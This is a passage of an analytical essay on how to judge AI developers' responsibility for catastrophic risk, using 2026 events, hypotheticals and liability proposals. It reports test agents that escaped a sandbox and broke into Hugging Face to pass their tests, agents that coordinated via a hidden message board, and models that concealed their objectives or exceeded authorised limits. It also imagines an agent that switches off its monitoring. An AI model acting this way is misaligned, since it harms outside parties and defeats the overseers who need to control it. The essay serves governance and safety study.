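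Anthropic then repeated its warnings to investors in its share prospectus, published on 26 October. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that people inside the company shared this concern. It also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for Musk's company SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

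Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one they left out. Anthropic's prospectus is therefore strong evidence that its directors had considered a catastrophe, but weak evidence of how likely the company thought one was. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down the danger and that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement. If he has read it correctly, Anthropic was asking investors to fund the process that Amodei had said companies must pursue "very carefully, if at all".

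### Promises to stop

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI adopted policies that set conditions for stopping development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the matching safety measures in place. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded each model's dangers from low to critical, and barred further development of any model still graded critical after safeguards.

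Both companies later loosened these conditions. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its rule to let work on a critical model continue if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk during development. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards fell short and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

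A serious argument for this change is that if only the more careful companies stop, the less careful ones will build the most powerful systems. But that argument was already available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise without that condition. The earlier policies are evidence of what each company thought a careful developer should do, before the rule became difficult to keep.

A few months later, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra was the first to meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI's highest grade. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, with restrictions on its cyber capabilities. Whether the 2023 rule would have allowed the release depends on how much credit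 OpenAI would have given its safeguards.

By then the company was already rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. On 28 September OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any training run for its most advanced models continues. A full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear engineers prepare, was still a goal. A run without such documentation after September 2026 would fall short of OpenAI's own published standard.

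### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for a way to pass their tests. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's account, published on 26 August, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) show what staff saw and when.

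| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using the message board to move through the network | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
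| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal service | Staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 19–21 July | A new alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests, connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the public |

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the message board was not apparent to the leaders who responded to the July outage. But Axios reports that responders had already traced suspicious activity to it on 27 June. Both statements can be true if the finding never reached those leaders. In that case, OpenAI would have had the information it needed, as the planners of Castle Bravo had Plank's letter, but would not have passed it on.

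OpenAI also described its own fault in two ways on the same day. In the technical report that Axios quotes, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter summary it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI therefore conceded only in the summary that staff ought to have responded sooner.

Some of what went wrong was hard to foresee. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the agents escaped by combining security flaws that nobody had previously identified. But the general kind of failure was familiar. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. In 2016, Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, co-wrote a description of a program that learned to steer a racing boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the course.

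OpenAI had knowingly accepted other risks. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it gives its public products because it wanted to learn what the models could do. It monitored much of its training and internal coding with software that reads a model's written reasoning as it works and flags dangerous behaviour, but it did not use this software on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

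That estimate needs some caution because OpenAI made the monitors better at detecting this sort of behaviour after it knew what had happened, and the version available in early July might have missed more. The same doubt applies to Los Alamos's re-estimate of the lithium-7 reaction after Bravo. The May and June observations are better evidence of what OpenAI could have known, since its staff made them before anyone outside the company was harmed.

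Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the breach, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's disclosure, on 30 July, concerned break-ins at three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A public warning in April might have led OpenAI to check its own tests. Anyone judging Anthropic later would need to know when its staff first noticed the break-ins, because the company could not have shared what it had not yet found.

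Amodei conceded that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He argued that a more capable group of agents, equally willing to attack targets outside its task, could have caused a catastrophe. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Amodei and OpenAI were both describing a disaster that almost happened, and people who see a near miss this way tend to become more careful. Any decision the two companies make after July 2026 will be made by people who had seen this warning and explained what it meant.

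### Pauses and a shelved model

Soon after the breach, OpenAI paused some uses of its most advanced models in research. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that its largest planned run stayed on hold while staff tested safeguards on smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) confirms the outline but relies on the company's own statements. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

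That same month Anthropic judged its own position differently. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic concluded in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Amodei called for a slower pace about four weeks later. He may have changed his mind because of new evidence, such as the outside investigation of the breach published on 26 August, or he may have thought that Anthropic's safeguards were adequate and the industry's were not. The two documents do not contradict each other, but anyone judging Anthropic's decisions that August will have to ask which one reflected its real view of the danger.

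In late September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI described the pause as costly because it could not know whether its rivals applied similar standards.

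OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, following the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) on 18 November that it was holding the model back. This is the clearest case in the record of a developer acting on a warning before any harm to the public. Nobody will learn what the model would have done if OpenAI had released it on schedule, so no outcome can show whether the decision was right.

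Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, moving the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than a hundred others, and would postpone the training again if its protections were still inadequate in January. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new top model to make its successors more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

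According to InfoCom, Anthropic said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. If so, it acted on foresight alone. It also acted by itself, though Mowshowitz had thought, after reading the prospectus, that it would do so only with the rest of the industry. But both companies kept releasing new models. *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month. Outsiders cannot tell how much the company gave up by delaying six weeks without seeing the schedule it would otherwise have followed.

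### Rules in force and rules under debate

The standards of the time for judging these decisions include several sets of rules, most of them new. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. Officials gained the power to fine them a year later. These duties mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe, but an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

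California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering this case. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it covers risks from models they use only internally. But it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July breach injured nobody, so it would qualify only under another heading, such as the one for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

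Federal legislation has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. In place of legislation, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

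The developers have also proposed stricter rules for themselves. Amodei wants authorities to be able to block the training or release of dangerous models, and wants companies that obey the rules to remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but left open who would enforce them. These proposals show which rules the executives thought necessary, and the executives kept building AI before anyone had adopted those rules.

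Others thought the proposals too weak or unnecessary. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing before the share sale. No single moral standard prevailed in 2026, so people who later judge the developers could not truthfully say that everyone accepted the risk or that everyone condemned it.

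### How far experts disagree

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least 10%.

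Amodei's lowest figure is about 26 times the superforecasters' median, partly because he included catastrophes short of extinction. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, perhaps those with the strongest views. But even the most eminent researchers disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work that made modern AI possible. Hinton has put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, while LeCun has dismissed such fears as nonsense.

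Forecasts of timing matter too, because a company that expects dangerous systems in 2027 has reason to prepare sooner than one that expects them in 2050. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals at every mainly non-physical job around 2050, if it does so this century. The institute thinks recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A developer who relied on the median forecast would therefore have been following expert opinion that the institute had publicly doubted.

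### Gaps in the record

Nobody outside the companies knows what risk their staff assign to particular decisions, such as restarting a test or starting a larger training run. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% covers everything that might go wrong with AI. If OpenAI estimated the probability of an escape during its July tests, it did not include the figure in its public summary.

The companies also choose what they publish. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei has acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). OpenAI has published its models' scores on a basic measure of prediction so that others can follow its progress, but the scores come from internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them. Independent evaluators have begun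 to work inside Anthropic, which could make later records more trustworthy if the evaluators can publish what the company would rather leave out.

OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face breach over the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the observations of late May and the decision of 27 June, for which the public has only the company's own account. More may emerge, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve its documents.

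A historian of 2026 will also have the AI agents' written reasoning, a kind of record that no historian of Bravo had. OpenAI quotes many lines of it, including some from agents that declined to join the attack. Its summary quotes nothing that the on-call staff wrote on 27 June, when they decided to let the test continue.

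## How would each standard judge AI developers?

Dale and Ellis run rival AI companies. In the same month, each is about to release an agent that will manage the computer systems of several hundred hospitals. The companies have run the same tests and installed the same safeguards, and each chief executive has received the same memo from a safety engineer. During testing, the agent sometimes switched off its monitoring software. The engineer estimates a one in 500 chance that it will do so in working hospitals and shut down equipment before anyone can stop it, killing about 10,000 patients. Fixing the fault would take three months. The agent should save about 40 patients a year by catching prescribing errors, so the delay would probably also lead to about ten deaths.

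Both executives publish a warning that the agent carries a small risk of a serious accident, and release the agent at once. At Dale's hospitals, it shuts down the equipment and 10,000 people die. At Ellis's, nothing goes wrong, engineers fix the fault three months later, and ten patients survive who would have died if he had waited.

### Four verdicts

Judged by outcome, Dale caused a catastrophe and Ellis saved ten lives. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, proposes a model bill that comes close to writing this standard into law. Developers of the most powerful models would have to pay, without proof of fault, if a model killed at least 100 people or did comparable damage. The bill classes frontier AI development as ultra-hazardous only when it causes a catastrophe, so Dale's release would count as ultra-hazardous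 and Ellis's would not, though they were equally dangerous. This is a sensible way to help victims who cannot see inside a company to prove negligence, but a poor way to judge the two executives.

On the evidence they had, both developers should have waited, because releasing at once was expected to cause 20 deaths and save about ten lives. Not reading the memo would excuse neither of them. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) apply the same foreseeability test to the makers of civilian AI that armies adopt. They add that developers may reduce their responsibility by making the foreseeable harm less likely.

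Dale might call his disaster a freak accident. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people often describe disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way, when the hazards were well known beforehand and organisations had failed to act on them. Their examples are all disasters, but the files of uneventful projects probably contain neglected warnings too. Ellis's file contains the same memo as Dale's. A warning proves that somebody saw a danger, but a judge still needs to know how large the danger seemed and what avoiding it would have required.

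Dale could also say that the agent acted on its own. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, warn that reckless agents might create "responsibility gaps", in which nobody can be held accountable for a harmful act. There is no such gap here, because the engineer had described the behaviour before the release.

If it is wrong to expose people to danger without their agreement, both executives wronged their patients. Publishing a warning was not the same as asking patients to agree, and the warning left out the engineer's estimate, so a patient could not have used it to choose another hospital.

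The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies this standard to extinction. He imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. He argues that Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5, had an even stronger duty of restraint, partly because the driver at least asks his passengers. GPT-5's release in August 2025 caused no such disaster, but that does not affect the argument. Häggström asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Like the Advisory Committee when it considered deliberate releases, he does not require each person's consent.

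Some people inside the industry accept much of this. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He wrote that the technology these companies are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

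Accepted practice is the most lenient standard. If most companies release agents with known faults, Dale and Ellis did nothing unusual. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing against building superintelligent AI, objects that Anthropic benefits from observers "grading on a curve". Judge Hand likewise refused to let tug owners set their own standard of care. Accepted practice can become stricter, though. Now that OpenAI has shelved a model and Anthropic has postponed training one, an executive who ignored a memo like Dale's would find it harder to say that nobody in the industry waits.

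### Expert disagreement

The hospital example has an agreed figure for the risk, but there is none for the larger catastrophes that AI executives warn about, so a developer can argue in defence that the experts disagree. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, dismisses the fear of extinction, and there is no record of past extinctions to check forecasts against. Judges usually accept a similar defence from doctors who followed one respectable body of medical opinion over another.

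But a doctor's patient can ask for a second opinion, and disagreement about a danger doesn't make the danger zero. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that LeCun is right and the risk is zero, but allows a 10% chance that Geoffrey Hinton's lower figure of 10% is right. His overall estimate should then be 1%, the same as the risk of jumping the bridge. The excuse therefore works only for someone with strong reasons to reject the worried experts' views altogether, and it doesn't work for an executive who has published a high estimate of his own.

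Häggström would make developers prove before release that the risk is small. He compares the GPT-4 Technical Report with LA-602, the report on atmospheric ignition. The GPT-4 Technical Report concluded that the model "probably" could not yet copy itself and gather resources, but called for more research, and LA-602 ended in much the same way. The comparison is a little unfair, because the physicists issued their report after the Trinity test. Häggström's demand may be impossible to meet for now. He argues that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that a sufficiently capable model could deceive its testers. If he is right, his standard would in effect ban the most advanced models until somebody finds a better way to show that the risk is small. A developer who thinks the danger is small would object that this assumes the danger is large.

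### Competition

Dale and Ellis can each say truthfully that if he had waited, the hospitals would have bought the other's agent, which had the same fault. But if both had waited, no patient would have been in danger.

The argument is more serious when the rival is another country. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) first sets out what a defender of racing has to assume, then criticises the conclusion. AI must be powerful enough to give whoever builds it first a decisive strategic advantage, the rival must actually be hurrying to build it, and the world must be much better off if the developer's side wins. A developer who believes all this on good evidence is choosing what they see as the lesser evil.

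Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a more cautious version in an interview that a reader quotes beneath Carlsmith's post. Speaking only for himself, he said he would stop if an AI that could do unlimited harm showed concrete signs of wanting to do so. In less clear cases, he would consider what a pause could achieve, since announcing one might persuade governments and other companies to act or might only make people laugh.

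The competition excuse is weak because it helps create the situation it describes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this point about imaginary companies that build digital copies of human brains. The race intensifies if every company acts on its fear of the others, and they would have less reason for that fear if they all disregarded it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse.

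One company cannot end a race by staying out of it, so this reply does not fully defeat the excuse. But Talbert's two assassins are both murderers, even though either could say that the victim would have died anyway. The excuse bears on how much difference a developer made, and it seems most believable from one who supports rules that would bind both him and his rivals. A developer who cites the competition and then lobbies against such rules presumably weakens his excuse.

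### The cost of delay

Sometimes a developer is right that waiting would lose more lives than it saved. If the hospital agent could be expected to save 200 patients a year instead of 40, a three-month delay would lose 50 lives to avoid 20 expected deaths. On those figures, Dale and Ellis would have been right to release it, and Dale would be in the same position as the blameless lorry driver.

The argument needs much larger benefits to justify a risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. In expected deaths, that equals a 0.075% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive. If a developer thinks a year of safety work could cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, the delay would therefore be worthwhile, even without counting anyone unborn. These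 figures are guesses, and the delay might achieve nothing if a rival used the year to catch up. Still, they suggest that the excuse is weakest for the developers who warn of the greatest danger.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström reports this and uses Aaronson's term for a person's limit, the "Faust parameter". He points out that the limit must cover all of the developers' products together. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk for 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

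The law professor Gabriel Weil offers another answer to the argument from benefits in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that governments can use grants or prizes to reward AI developers for good they are not paid for, and that letting developers leave the risks to other people is a badly aimed subsidy because it favours dangerous work as much as useful work.

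### Government encouragement

When an elected government opposes slowing AI down, developers have an excuse they could not have created themselves. President Trump rejected a slowdown in 2026, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists his administration among critics of regulation who cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. An executive who stopped anyway might seem to be putting their own judgement above the voters'.

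But being allowed to build something doesn't oblige a company to build it, and American voters cannot consent on behalf of people in other countries. The government was also divided. On 30 September, senators of both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for misuse of advanced AI (Grande 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A draft bill described a week later would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The excuse also depends on how honestly the companies informed the officials who encouraged them. If the companies informed them fully, it seems right to blame the officials too, but the companies would still bear some of the blame.

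### Warning people and carrying on

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anyone who publishes such a statement can no longer claim ignorance of the risk. He could still say he did not know the details, such as which fault would cause the disaster or when, but Archer did not know which way the wind would blow either. If the risk was unjustified, going ahead would therefore make him reckless rather than negligent under the Model Penal Code.

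He might still plead moral ignorance, saying he sincerely thought the gamble was permissible. On Rosen's view, that could excuse him if he had examined the objections honestly, but on Harman's it would not. Carlsmith cannot make this plea, because he wrote that the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the existential risk of anyone, including Anthropic, developing superintelligence. He would have to argue that his own work at Anthropic makes the outcome less bad.

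A later judge would also want to know what Carlsmith gained. When readers challenged him for accepting shares in Anthropic, he agreed that what is best for a shareholder might not be best for the world. He said he would keep the shares for now, partly for what he could donate and partly for himself and his family, and might give them up later. Admitting a conflict of interest helps others allow for it, but he would still lose money if the company chose to stop.

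A developer who spoke openly about the risks is easier to convict, because his own words prove what he knew. But one who believed the same and kept quiet took the same risk and also deceived people, so he seems more to blame. An audience that punishes only those who spoke up is probably mistaking a missing document for evidence of innocence.

AI developers should get credit for candour about risks to the extent that people could act on what they disclosed. A numerical risk estimate given to regulators before a release lets them intervene. A company that warns only of a "small risk" can later say it told everyone, even though it gave nobody enough information to act. Even a perfect warning does not establish consent, because people who learn that AI may kill them cannot opt out of the risk.

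### If the danger proves small

A third executive, Flynn, receives the same memo and waits three months. While fixing the fault, her engineers discover that a lock in the hospital equipment would have prevented the disaster even without the fix. Ten patients have died because of a delay that turned out to be unnecessary. Judged by outcome, she did worse than Ellis, but she was the only one of the three who chose correctly on the evidence she had.

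If the engineer had put the risk at one in 50,000, the expected toll would have been a fifth of a death, and a delay that led to ten deaths would have been too cautious even if the lock had turned out not to exist. People rarely blame anyone for this mistake, because the ten families would never learn that a computer could have caught the error. Weil gives a real and possibly larger example. He writes that strict American regulation almost entirely stifled nuclear power, which has proved much safer than coal or gas. High building costs also held nuclear power back, so regulators are not responsible for all the deaths from the coal that utilities burned instead, but they probably share responsibility for some.

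Those who judge by exposure will judge Flynn even more leniently, because withholding a new benefit does not put anyone in danger. That defence is weaker for a government that bans anyone from releasing a product, because the ban also stops people from choosing the benefit for themselves.

### Verdicts before the outcome

A fair judgment of Ellis has to be made before the hospitals switch the agent on, or at least from documents written by then. One way is to set a limit on risk in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses using such limits to decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to state the levels at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Companies have mostly defined these levels by what a model can do, and it is unclear whether that keeps the risk acceptable. If Ellis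 had written that he would never accept more than a one-in-10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people, the memo would have shown on the day he approved the release that it exceeded his limit.

A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters, so it would be easier to score a company on its forecasts of more common events over a fixed period, such as how many times its agents will evade monitoring in the next six months. A company that gets those forecasts badly wrong presumably deserves less trust about rare disasters too.

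Published safety cases give judges the reasoning as well as the number. But Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can carry out risk management as a ritual, producing documents and audits without making anything safer. Häggström adds that test results are worthless if the model can deceive its testers, and that testers already know they miss abilities, because people kept finding new ones in GPT-4 for months after its release. A safety case would therefore be better evidence of what a developer considered than of how safe the model was.

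Outside evaluators could help most where the developer's own judgement is likely to be distorted. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that decisions about AI risks should not involve only people with vast amounts of money or power at stake. He thinks even staff who have worked hard to make a system safe cannot be trusted to think critically about its dangers, because it is difficult to keep in mind both that work and the possibility that the system is still dangerous. An evaluator whom the company pays and can dismiss may also come to find it difficult to think critically about the dangers.

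### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil wants courts to punish developers for taking catastrophic risks even when no catastrophe occurs. Ordinary damages cannot deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or shut down the courts, so he proposes adding punitive damages when a system does a small amount of harm that could easily have been much worse.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. The developer would pay for that risk as well as the harm it did, so each participant would receive $100,000 plus an equal share of the expected loss, $20 million.

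American law is an obstacle because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to allow awards that are a high multiple of the actual loss. In this example, the punitive award is 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. He concedes that estimating the risk would be hard, but argues that any policy for reducing AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury would know more than a regulator does beforehand because it would have seen how the system failed. However, the jury would also be prone to hindsight bias. If that bias doubled its estimate of the risk from 0.2% to 0.4%, the punitive award would rise by $2 billion.

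The award could also be too small. In the simple version of the example, the developer pays only if a near miss happens and somebody sues. If the chance of that is one in four, the developer's expected cost from a $2 billion award is only $500 million before release. Ellis, whose agent hurt nobody, would pay nothing.

A company might also learn to avoid the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In an online discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that this was a real danger. He proposed basing damages largely on how far preventing the small harm would also prevent the catastrophe. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that courts are unlikely to find enough small harms that reliably indicate a larger danger, so the signal to developers would probably be noisy. It proposes that the government instead insure the largest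 risks and charge each developer according to the danger it poses.

A related paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes adapting for AI developers the rules for nuclear power stations, whose operators pay for damage without proof of fault, but only up to a limit. Weil objects that engineers know how to run a nuclear power station safely, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear the whole risk. The paper responds that bankruptcy already limits a company's liability in practice.

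Weil would also require developers to buy more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. This rule comes closest to judging Dale and Ellis alike, since an insurer who read the memo would have charged both for the danger before either released anything. But insurers may refuse to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Under Weil's rule, a developer with neither an insurer nor enough capital to cover itself could not release the model. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil acknowledges that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, that liability does little to restrain governments, and that his damages would not work for a danger that gives no warning.

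### Blame and disclosure

Penalties for near misses give companies a reason to hide them. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face breach and received a subpoena from Alabama, and other companies have probably noticed. Kroll and colleagues list "no bad news" cultures among the conditions that precede disasters, and a developer who expects blame for every report may create such a culture.

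Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, though not for accidents or crimes. This works partly because pilots seldom profit from their mistakes, but an AI company may profit from a risk it knowingly took.

The law could instead make hiding a near miss more expensive than admitting it. A company that cares only about money will disclose a near miss if the penalty for doing so is smaller than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the penalty for concealment is $2 billion and investigators discover one hidden incident in five, the penalty after disclosure must be below $400 million. Protecting whistleblowers or placing evaluators inside the company would improve detection,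 which would allow a higher penalty after disclosure. Moral judgement can also be more lenient towards people who disclose. Ellis would deserve some credit for publishing the memo after his uneventful release, since nobody would otherwise know how close his patients had come to harm, but he would still be to blame for having ignored it.
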